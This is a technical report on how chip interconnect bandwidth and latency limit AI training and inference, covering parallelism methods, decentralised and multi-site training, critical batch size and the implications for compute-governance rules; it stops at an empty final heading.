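# Communication limits on AI training and AI agents, and their use in governance

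## How AI chips are linked and why regulators care

Large AI models run on many chips that must keep exchanging data. The speed of the links between the chips and the delay before a message arrives limit how large a model a developer can train in a given time, how far apart the chips can be, and where someone can copy and run the finished model. Governments and researchers have drawn up rules that depend on these limits. Some count the chips in a *cluster*, a group of chips joined by fast links. Others would slow the links, record the traffic that crosses them, or time a signal to check where a chip is.

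Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market NVIDIA dominates, or Google's equivalent, the TPU. Engineers call the links and switches that join them the *interconnect*.

### One training step

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it turns input text into output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and each adjustment is one training step.

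In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the weights. The developer splits each batch of text among the chips. Each chip runs its share through the model, which predicts the next *token* (a unit of text, roughly a short word) at each point, and compares the predictions with the actual text. It then works backwards through the model to compute a *gradient*, which contains a proposed change to every weight and so takes up about as much data as the weights. The gradients differ because each chip has processed different text. The chips exchange their gradients, average them, and apply the same average to every copy of the model, so that all the copies are identical when the next step begins.

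Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 of these steps, each using 63 million tokens. Models of that size do not fit on one chip, so developers also split the weights across chips, which then have to exchange more data within each step.

The exchange need not add any time. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that a chip can send the gradient for one layer of the model while still computing the gradient for another. But if a developer doubles the number of chips and keeps the batch the same, each chip has half as much text to process and must still exchange a gradient as large as before. Past some number of chips, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, and expensive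 hardware sits idle. The chips also have to wait for the slowest one. Two Google network engineers, Koley and Singh (2026), write in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that one stalled machine can stop all the rest in a job of this kind.

Running a finished model, called *inference*, involves no gradients because the weights stay fixed. A company can run copies of the model on small groups of chips on different continents, and the copies never need to exchange data. The chips within each group do exchange data, and the delay of each message (its latency) can matter more than the amount of data, because the model cannot start on a token until it has the previous one. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore treats latency as a separate constraint on inference speed, alongside arithmetic, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

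Google now builds separate chips for training and inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) compares two ways of wiring 1,024 chips. In the grid-like layout that suits training, a message between the two most distant chips takes 16 hops. Google's inference layout cuts that to seven, which helps because in many current models any chip may need to send a token's data to any other.

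### Bandwidth and latency

*Bandwidth* is the amount of data that a link carries per second. *Latency* is the delay before a message sent over the link arrives. The time to deliver a message is roughly the sum of two terms:

time = latency + (size of message ÷ bandwidth)

The time needed to send a very large message depends almost entirely on its size and the link's bandwidth. Koley and Singh give the example of sending a petabyte of training data (a million gigabytes) to a data centre, which takes 22.2 hours over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and 0.7 hours over one of 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). Sending the data across an ocean rather than across the street adds only a fraction of a second.

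Over long distances, latency comes mostly from the time light takes to travel through the fibre. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre adds about 5 microseconds (µs) and 1,000 km adds about 5 milliseconds (ms) each way. Equipment adds little. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* allows about 28 µs per site for switches to convert light into electrical signals and back. An operator using ordinary fibre therefore needs a shorter route to reduce the delay.

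Latency alone can limit how fast a model runs when it is split between distant sites. Microsoft has joined two sites by fibre in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. A round trip between them takes at least 11.3 ms. Suppose an operator ran the first half of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, in Wisconsin and the second half in Atlanta. For every token, the Wisconsin site would send an intermediate result of about 16 kilobytes and wait for the finished token to come back. Transmitting 16 kilobytes takes 1.3 µs on a 100 Gb/s link and 0.04 µs on a 3.2 Tb/s link, so the wait is about 11.3 ms on either one. Erdil uses the example of a single machine that serves this model at 70 tokens per second, or about 14 ms per token. Adding the round trip to Atlanta would cut that to about 39 tokens per second for each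 user, and extra bandwidth would not restore the lost speed.

Exchanging gradients is closer to the petabyte case, since the messages are large and sent once per step. Distance alone therefore harms training less than newcomers tend to expect.

### The ladder of links

The links that chips use fall into four broad classes. The table gives figures for late 2026, with bandwidth counted in one direction.

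| Link | Bandwidth, each way | Who shares it | Delay, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack (NVIDIA Vera Rubin) | 12 Tb/s | One chip | About 0.02 µs for 2 m |
| Between racks in one data centre | 1.8 Tb/s | One chip | About 5 µs for 500 m |
| Between data centres | 50 to 100 Tb/s per pair of fibres | All the chips at a site | 10 ms for 1,000 km |
| Home internet (US median) | 143.5 Mb/s down, 38.5 Mb/s up | One household or phone | 30 ms |

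The delays in the top three rows come from distance alone, and switches add to them.

The top two rows use NVIDIA's current specifications for its Vera Rubin system, which puts 72 GPUs in a rack. Chip makers and telecoms companies measure link speeds differently. NVIDIA quotes 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each GPU's links inside the rack, adding both directions together. At eight bits to a byte, that is 12 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that the company had lowered the figure after launch. Earlier coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, gives the old figure of 3.6 TB/s.

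Fast links can extend beyond a single rack. Google uses them to connect its training chips in groups of 9,600, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. A rule that counted only the chips in one rack would miss most of the group.

For the third row, Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 Gb/s on each pair of fibres, or about 51 Tb/s. Tim Doiron of Nokia, writing in Optical Connections Magazine's *Spring 2026* (2026), puts the capacity at nearly 100 Tb/s when equipment uses a wider range of wavelengths. Both figures are higher than those for the links inside a rack, but a whole site has to share this capacity. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs. If all of them sent data over one pair of fibres at 100 Tb/s, each would get 2.5 Gb/s, about 1/700 of what it has for reaching the next rack. An operator can lay more fibre, and cables hold many pairs, so the limit between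 data centres depends partly on how much the operator spends.

Households do not have that option. The medians in the last row cover the first half of 2026 and come from SpeedOf.Me, a service that people use to test their own connections, on phones as well as computers. Good home fibre is much faster. IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* gives medians of about 375 Mb/s down and 321 Mb/s up for AT&T's fibre customers. A participant in training has to send gradients as well as receive them, so upload speed is usually the bottleneck. The gradient of a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is one terabyte. A Rubin GPU could send that to another rack in about 4.4 seconds, while the median American connection would take 2.4 days to upload it.

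### Why concentration makes training visible

*Compute* means computing power, and *compute governance* means regulating AI through the hardware it needs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) summarizes the usual case for it, which has three parts. First, training requires physical infrastructure that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Second, governments can use export controls to keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Third, compute can be counted, and the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (its FLOP) gives a rough measure of what the model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, placing extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

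The claim about detection depends on training being concentrated in a few large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that developers have historically trained their largest models in single large data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a handful of companies. In mid-2025, it put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, enough for some 80,000 households. Newer sites are far bigger, too big to build in secret. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre, for example, will use more power than Los Angeles, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

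However, Ansari notes that a power meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way. The thresholds in force rely on figures that developers report themselves. Visibility therefore means only that a government can find the buildings and knows whom to ask about the chips' use.

Epoch AI estimates, in its article on training over the internet, that the world had about 15.7 million *H100-equivalents* of AI chips at the end of 2025 (capacity expressed as a number of NVIDIA's H100 chips). The largest single site held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Developers haven't been able to pool chips freely across sites, largely because it is difficult to exchange gradients over slow links. If that difficulty went away, a regulator who monitored only the largest sites would miss training runs spread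 across smaller ones.

Developers have a strong reason to spread training over several sites, because power is hard to find in one place. Large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), and the company has added more than 120,000 miles of fibre for a dedicated network between its AI sites. Koley and Singh also say that Google spreads its AI work over several campuses because moving data to where the power is available is easier than moving the power. Google DeepMind has already trained models across campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, though companies also plan several single sites of more than a gigawatt by 2030.

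### Multi-site and decentralised training

Spreading a run over several places can mean two different things, and writers have confused them. Engineers long used "distributed training" for any run on more than one chip, which now includes the training of every large model. Epoch AI's article on the power problem uses "decentralized" for a single company with two dozen data centres linked by its own fibre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a piece of journalism from March 2025, applies the same word to runs by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, and reports the worry that governments could lose track of who has enough compute for a frontier model.

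Kryś and colleagues propose classifying training runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many places it sits in. xAI trained Grok 3 on its own in one place. They call training *distributed* when one party uses several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They call it *decentralised* when many parties contribute compute from many places, as happened with INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights organised by the start-up Prime Intellect. They found no example of many parties pooling chips in one place.

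Their definition of decentralised training also requires that no central body coordinate the work. Read strictly, it excludes every existing project, and they concede that none is yet fully decentralised. A looser definition is more useful, so from here on *decentralised training* means many independent contributors training one model over the public internet, whether or not somebody organises them. *Multi-site training* means one developer training one model over several distant data centres.

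A multi-site run is much easier to regulate than a decentralised one. It still has an owner whom a regulator can contact, and Epoch AI considers such a network easy to track because it consists of large data centres on dedicated fibre. A decentralised run may have no one in charge and no site worth inspecting. Kryś and colleagues worry that nobody could shut down a dangerous model in a network of equals, where any member can drop out without halting the work. Multi-site training weakens the assumption that a run happens in one place, but not the assumption that there are few owners. Decentralised training would undo both if it could reach the scale of the leading models over links like those in the bottom row of the table.

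This report explains how to estimate how large a training run a given set of links can carry, how far apart the run's sites can be, and where a copied model could run. With those estimates, a reader can judge whether a rule based on clusters, link speeds, traffic or signal delay would catch the activity its drafters had in mind, and how cheaply a developer could get around it.

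## Working out how much data a training run must move

How much data a training run moves depends on how the developer divides the work among the chips. There are four basic ways to divide it. Depending on how the developer combines these methods, two runs of the same model on the same number of chips can differ more than tenfold in traffic.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* is the arrangement from the previous section, in which copies of the model exchange gradients once per step. A copy can occupy a single chip or, for a large model, a hundred or more. The copies exchange nothing in the middle of a step, so data parallelism tolerates delay better than the other methods.

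*Pipeline parallelism* divides the model by depth. A language model is a stack of layers, and each chip or group of chips (a *stage*) holds a few consecutive layers. For every token, a stage receives a list of numbers called *activations*, runs it through its layers and passes a new list of the same length (the model's *width*) to the next stage. During the backward pass, stages send gradients of the same size in the opposite direction.

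If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into micro-batches and feed them in one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the share of time that chips still sit idle under the simplest schedule:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + micro-batches)

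With 16 stages, the chips idle 48% of the time if there are 16 micro-batches and 19% if there are 64. A developer can also reduce idle time by giving each stage several separate groups of layers, but each micro-batch then passes through the stages several times, which multiplies the traffic.

*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer across chips. Most of a layer's work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and each chip holds a slice of every table. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the chips must combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications before continuing. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, calls the method "chatty" and advises keeping it inside one server.

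*Expert parallelism* applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small router picks one or a few experts for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so in every such layer a token's activations must go to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must come back. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight per token. Its developers restricted the router so that a token's eight experts sit on at most four servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

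Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete. They reason that a developer can split a single multiplication only along the data or along the weights, and that any further division must give different multiplications to different chips, either by layer or by expert. Engineers also talk about sequence or context parallelism, which spreads one long text over several chips. *How To Scale Your Model* treats it as a form of data parallelism with some extra traffic.

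### Why large runs combine them

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, is old, but Meta published the figures needed for a full estimate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training it on 16,384 H100 chips. Eight chips shared each layer, 16 such groups formed a pipeline that held one copy of the model, and 128 copies trained in parallel (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384).

The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to that run, at two bytes per number. *P* is the number of weights, *b* the number of tokens in a batch (16.8 million), *w* the width (16,384) and *L* the number of layers (126). *D* is the number of copies, *S* the number of stages, *T* the number of chips that share a layer and *E* the number of groups of experts.

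| Method | What it divides | What the chips send | When | Numbers sent per step | Llama 3.1 405B, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients for the weights | Once per step | 2P(D − 1) | 206 TB |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers | Activations, and their gradients on the way back | Between stages, for every micro-batch | 2bw(S − 1) | 16 TB |
| Tensor | The matrices in each layer | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications | 4bwL(T − 1) | 1,940 TB |
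| Expert | The experts in each layer | Activations, and their gradients on the way back | In every layer with experts | 2bw(L − 1)(E − 1) ÷ E | None |

The tensor formula is for small groups of chips, and the expert formula is for models that route each token to one expert. Models that route each token to several experts send more data. Meta used the schedule in which micro-batches pass through the stages repeatedly, so its actual pipeline traffic was some multiple of 16 TB.

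Tensor parallelism accounts for about nine-tenths of the data moved, which is why Meta confined it to the fast links inside each eight-chip server. Data parallelism moves more data than pipeline parallelism, but Meta gave it the longest routes. Its exchanges can overlap with the arithmetic, so a slow route delays training less.

If Meta had used data parallelism alone, with 16,384 copies of the model, the chips would have moved about 26,500 TB per step by the same formula. That is 12 times as much as with the combination it used, and most of it would have crossed the slower links between servers. Each copy would also have been too large for its chip's memory. How To Scale Your Model allows ten bytes of memory per weight for a common training method, or about 4 TB for this model, and an H100 has 80 GB.

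Combining parallelism methods saves traffic because each method's traffic grows no faster than its own number of divisions, while the number of chips is the product of all the divisions. Developers of large models have therefore long combined the methods. Falcon-180B (2023) used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. In a lecture on large-scale training, Narayanan gives 8-way tensor, 12-way pipeline and 64-way data parallelism for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, for a total of 6,144 chips.

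For mixture-of-experts models, UW PLSE's *Parallelism in ML Training* (2026) shows a combination of pipeline, expert and data parallelism. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with that combination, and without tensor parallelism, on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with the links inside each server cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the slower links as the reason for avoiding tensor parallelism. Anyone who proposes to limit one class of link should expect other developers to respond as DeepSeek did, by dividing the work differently.

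### The formula for data parallelism

Rules that depend on communication limits are mostly concerned with traffic between copies of a model, because a developer who spreads a run over several pods or sites will usually put whole copies in each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a simple way to estimate it. Imagine a central server that collects the gradients from every copy, averages them and returns the result. In each step, each copy sends one gradient and receives one. The link to that copy therefore needs

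rate each way = weights × bytes per weight ÷ step time

Developers rarely publish the step time, but a reader can work it out. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. So

step time = 6 × weights × tokens per batch ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip)

For Llama 3.1 405B, one training step takes 6 × 405 billion parameters × 16.8 million tokens, or about 4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Meta's 16,384 chips each ran at 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> together, so a step took 6.2 seconds. This calculation must use the speed the chips achieve in practice. Meta's chips ran at 41% of their rated speed, so using the rated speed would give a step of 2.5 seconds and a traffic estimate more than twice as high.

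At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 810 GB. Dividing by 6.2 seconds gives 131 GB/s in each direction.

The 131 GB/s figure is for a whole copy of the model, which Meta spread over 128 chips. Each chip's share is about 1 GB/s, or 2% of what its 400 Gb/s network link can carry, so the network inside a data centre can easily handle this traffic. If a developer moved one copy to another building, the link between the buildings would have to carry all 131 GB/s.

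Scher and Thiergart chose their assumptions to give a low figure, and the real traffic was higher. In large runs, the chips normally average the gradients among themselves instead of using a central server. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each chip receives almost two numbers for every number in its part of the gradient, which brings the rate to about 260 GB/s. Switches that add the gradients inside the network can roughly halve this. Meta also sent its gradients at four bytes per weight. Each chip averaged the gradients for only a slice of the weights, updated that slice, then shared the new values. If the new values were sent at two bytes each, a copy would have sent and received about 390 GB/s.

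The formula can thus underestimate traffic by a factor of three for an ordinary run. It can also greatly overestimate traffic if the developer uses methods to reduce it, which a later section covers.

### The same sum over a home connection

Epoch AI applied this reasoning in December 2025 to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with participants who can upload 60 megabits per second. The estimate has three steps:

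1. 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000 steps.
2. 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days, for each step.
3. 235,000 steps × 8.3 days ≈ 1.95 million days, or about 5,300 years.

Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000 years. The factor of 2 in the second step covers sending the gradient and then receiving the average. A household that could do both at once, at the same speed, would need about 2,700 years, and 16-bit gradients would cut that to about 1,300. More volunteers would not help, because each one would still have to exchange a full gradient in every step.

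The formula also gives the link speed needed to meet a deadline. Finishing 235,000 steps in 100 days allows at most 37 seconds per step. Sending 671 billion 32-bit weights in that time requires 584 Gb/s each way, nearly 10,000 times the household's link speed.

The 5,000-year figure covers only ordinary data parallelism, with a full exchange after every batch, and ignores the fact that each household would need room for a complete copy of the model. Existing decentralised training projects exchange much less, so the figure is best read as a measure of how much traffic they have to eliminate, rather than as a forecast for decentralised training.

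### Pipelines and the width of the model

For a pipeline, the traffic between one stage and the next is

rate each way = tokens per second × width × bytes per number

In the Llama run, each copy processed 131,072 tokens per step, and each token's activations took up 33 kilobytes. One crossing between stages therefore carried 4.3 GB each way per step, or 0.7 GB/s, about 1/190 of the 131 GB/s that the copy needed for its gradients.

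The pipeline's advantage shrinks when more tokens cross the same link. If a developer put the first half of the layers of all 128 copies at one site and the second half at another, every token in the batch would cross the link, which would carry 550 GB each way per step, or 89 GB/s. If each site held 64 complete copies instead, it could add up its own gradients first and exchange only the 810 GB total, which would require 131 GB/s. The pipeline moves less data only while the number of tokens crossing per step is smaller than the number of weights divided by the width, or about 25 million for this model.

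Wider models make better use of a slow link. Doubling a model's width doubles the number of activations sent for each token, but it also doubles both dimensions of the matrices, so the arithmetic for each token quadruples. The chips therefore do twice as much work for every byte they send. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, call this the *square-cube law*, after the rule that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area. In their version, the batch grows with the width, so traffic grows with the square of the width and computation with the cube, but the ratio between them changes in the same way.

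Data parallelism gains nothing from this. A larger model has a larger gradient, in the same proportion as its arithmetic.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the argument on 12 servers connected at 500 Mb/s, each with one GPU holding one layer. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time with a small model, 32% with layers 4,096 numbers wide, and 82% with layers as wide as those of GPT-3 (12,288). Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, about the delay between continents, reduced GPU use to 3% with the small model and 60% with the widest layers.

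Those results do not carry over directly to current hardware. The GPUs were V100s, a 2017 design, and a faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner, so it needs a faster link to stay as busy. Models also grow more slowly in width than in size. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many weights as the 70-billion version but is only twice as wide. Some of the remaining growth is in depth, which also helps a pipeline because a stage that holds more layers does more arithmetic between messages of the same size.

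### Common errors

Confusing bits with bytes throws an estimate off by a factor of eight. The Llama figure of 131 GB/s is 1,048 Gb/s, enough to fill two and a half 400 Gb/s links. Someone who misread it as 131 Gb/s would conclude that one link had two-thirds of its capacity to spare.

Bandwidth and traffic figures can also differ because some count one direction and others count both. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the H800's links inside a server as 400 GB/s, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts them at 160 GB/s. Most of the gap arises because the larger figure adds both directions together. Each direction is rated at 200 GB/s, and real transfers fall somewhat short of that. Similarly, the Llama copy moves 810 GB of gradients each way, or 1,620 GB in all, and either number is right if the link's capacity is counted in the same way. Comparisons between published estimates also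 depend on the bytes assumed per weight, since Scher and Thiergart use two and Epoch AI uses four.

How To Scale Your Model notes that when communication and computation overlap fully, a training step takes as long as the slower of the two. The most serious mistake is to add the two times together. On a 131 GB/s link, sending the Llama gradient takes 6.2 seconds and so does the arithmetic. With full overlap the step takes 6.2 seconds, but adding the times would give 12.4.

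Full overlap is hard to reach, though. With plain data parallelism, there is no gradient to send until the backward pass begins, about a third of the way through the step. Hiding the exchange completely would therefore require at least 195 GB/s. Tensor parallelism allows less overlap, since each multiplication usually has to wait for the result of the previous one.

In DeepSeek-V3's training, expert traffic took about as long as the arithmetic, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the time per step. The developers wrote a schedule that processes one micro-batch while sending the data of another, which overlapped nearly all of the traffic with arithmetic. To run it, they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for moving data.

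## Finding the largest run that one cluster can finish

A developer who wants to train a larger model in the same time needs more chips, but at some point exchanging data between them takes so long that adding more is no longer worthwhile. In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made the first full estimate of that point. Their simulation searches through the ways of combining the four kinds of parallelism on a given number of chips and picks the fastest.

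They found that as three-month runs on H100s grow past about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data. Past about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, no number of chips can finish the run in three months.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices. As Epoch AI explains, multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows each takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers in and out of memory. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices with about 900 rows to run at full speed. With smaller ones, it sits idle part of the time while data moves to and from memory. Spreading a run over more chips splits the matrices into smaller pieces, and the links between chips become a bottleneck in the same way.

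Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the efficiency limit where chips fall below 80% of the speed that a single chip can sustain. For ordinary (dense) models, that happens at 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on V100s, 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> on A100s and 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> on H100s. The H100 is the fastest of the three chips, yet it has a lower limit than the A100 because NVIDIA sped up its arithmetic more than its memory and links. Their equations imply that

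efficiency limit ∝ (link bandwidth² × memory bandwidth ÷ arithmetic speed²)²

where each quantity is the total for one server. Halving the bandwidth between servers would lower the limit sixteenfold.

These figures are optimistic, since the simulation leaves out chip failures and some smaller operations. But a developer can go past the efficiency limit by paying more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would still do about five times as much work.

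### The latency limit, line by line

The second limit comes from steps that have to happen one after another. Epoch AI derives it as follows, for a model with *N* weights, a batch of *B* tokens and a run lasting time *t*:

1. By a common rule of thumb, the most efficient use of compute is to train on 20 tokens per weight, or 20*N* tokens in all.
2. The run therefore takes 20*N* ÷ *B* steps.
3. Each step can last at most *t* ÷ (20*N* ÷ *B*), which equals *tB* ÷ 20*N*.
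4. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each has to wait for the one before. A step therefore lasts at least 4 × layers × latency.
5. The minimum in line 4 must fit into the time in line 3, which gives

N ≤ t·B / (80 · layers · latency)

*Latency* here means the shortest possible time to do one multiplication and exchange its results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100, and network delays are similar.

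Epoch AI assumes 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a run of three months, or 7.9 million seconds:

N ≤ (7.9 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ÷ (80 × 120 × 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>

That is about 400 trillion weights. At six operations per weight per token, training such a model would take 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

A run at this limit would take 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds per step, about 1,400 times the 4.5-millisecond minimum for its 126 layers, so this kind of latency is negligible in runs of that size. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, it would begin to reduce efficiency at about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, a ninth of the absolute limit, because the pipeline schedule with the least delay leaves many chips idle.

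The largest run in FLOP depends on the square of *N*, so modest changes in the assumptions move it a long way:

| Change to the assumptions | Effect on the latency limit, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Six months instead of three | 4 times higher |
| Half as many layers | 4 times higher |
| Batches of 16.8 million tokens, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 18 times higher |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds | 100 times higher |
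| 120 tokens per weight instead of 20 | 6 times lower |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think latency can be cut by at most about tenfold without a very different kind of hardware. Epoch AI adds that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance. Developers have far more control over batch size than over latency.

### Critical batch size

A batch is a sample of text, and its gradient is an estimate of how the weights should change. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate, so the developer can take fewer, bigger steps. The *critical batch size* is roughly the size beyond which adding more text barely improves the estimate.

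Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the trade-off as

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

A run with batches of the critical size needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. With batches ten times that size, it needs 11 times the minimum number of tokens and 1.1 times the minimum number of steps. The larger batches therefore require 5.5 times as much arithmetic and reduce the number of steps by 45%.

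The critical batch size therefore limits how many chips a developer can use and how large a model it can train in a given time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this batch size grows with the sixth root of a run's compute, which gives about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. They expected the number of layers to grow at nearly the same rate. The two roughly cancel out in the latency formula, so a fixed batch of 4 million tokens gives a similar answer to the full simulation.

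Days before they published, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a more generous law:

critical batch size = 17.75 × (training tokens)<sup>0.47</sup>

For the same run, this law gives about 105 million tokens. When Epoch AI used it in the simulation, the efficiency limit rose from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. An even steeper law from DeepSeek, in which the batch grows with the cube root of compute, raised the limit to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that "rather optimistic".

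Measurements since then mostly support the middle law. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 3.3 billion weights and found an exponent of 0.46, almost the same as Zhang's, despite using a different training method. They also found that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens, not on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from a newer formula for training loss.

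Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points in a run. They took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest that did not noticeably worsen the results. That size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size as training went on, they trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps with slightly better results.

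Merrill and colleagues also tested the usual shortcut for estimating the critical size, measuring how much gradients vary from one example to another, and found that its estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph based their sixth-root assumption on the theory behind this shortcut, so that assumption now looks too cautious.

In a smaller experiment with 10.4 billion training tokens, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality with batches of up to 2 million tokens. Zhang's law gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Zhang and colleagues define the critical size as the point where training needs 20% more data.

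All these experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, while a dense model trained with 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would have about 13 trillion. The levelling-off that Merrill and colleagues saw may also mean that the critical batch size stops growing, and they were unsure whether their results fit a law like Zhang's. Still, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with far less compute and already used batches of 63 million tokens, more than twice what the sixth-root law allows for a run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

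### How close today's runs are

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one-fortieth of the original efficiency limit. Newer models have probably used more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. The estimate assumes 200,000 H100s, or the equivalent in Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% of their rated speed. A run of that size is one-fifteenth of the original efficiency limit and about 1/15,000 of the latency limit.

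In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that training runs would reach 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in "around 3 years", or late 2027. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the 400-fold increase would take 3.7 to 4.3 years, so by Epoch AI's own figures the date should have been between mid-2028 and early 2029.

Growth has followed that slower schedule, which projected a run of roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by now. Nesov expects 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest models of 2027 and 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> for those of 2028.

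Single sites are growing fast enough to make this possible. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Huawei's Horinger data centre has 7% as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, Colossus 2 could do nearly 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months, and perhaps twice that in 8-bit arithmetic.

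According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size training runs each month by the end of 2027. At Nesov's figure of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, that is about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months.

Developers may not use a whole site for one run, though. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue the pattern, but OpenAI used less.

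### What rack-scale links change

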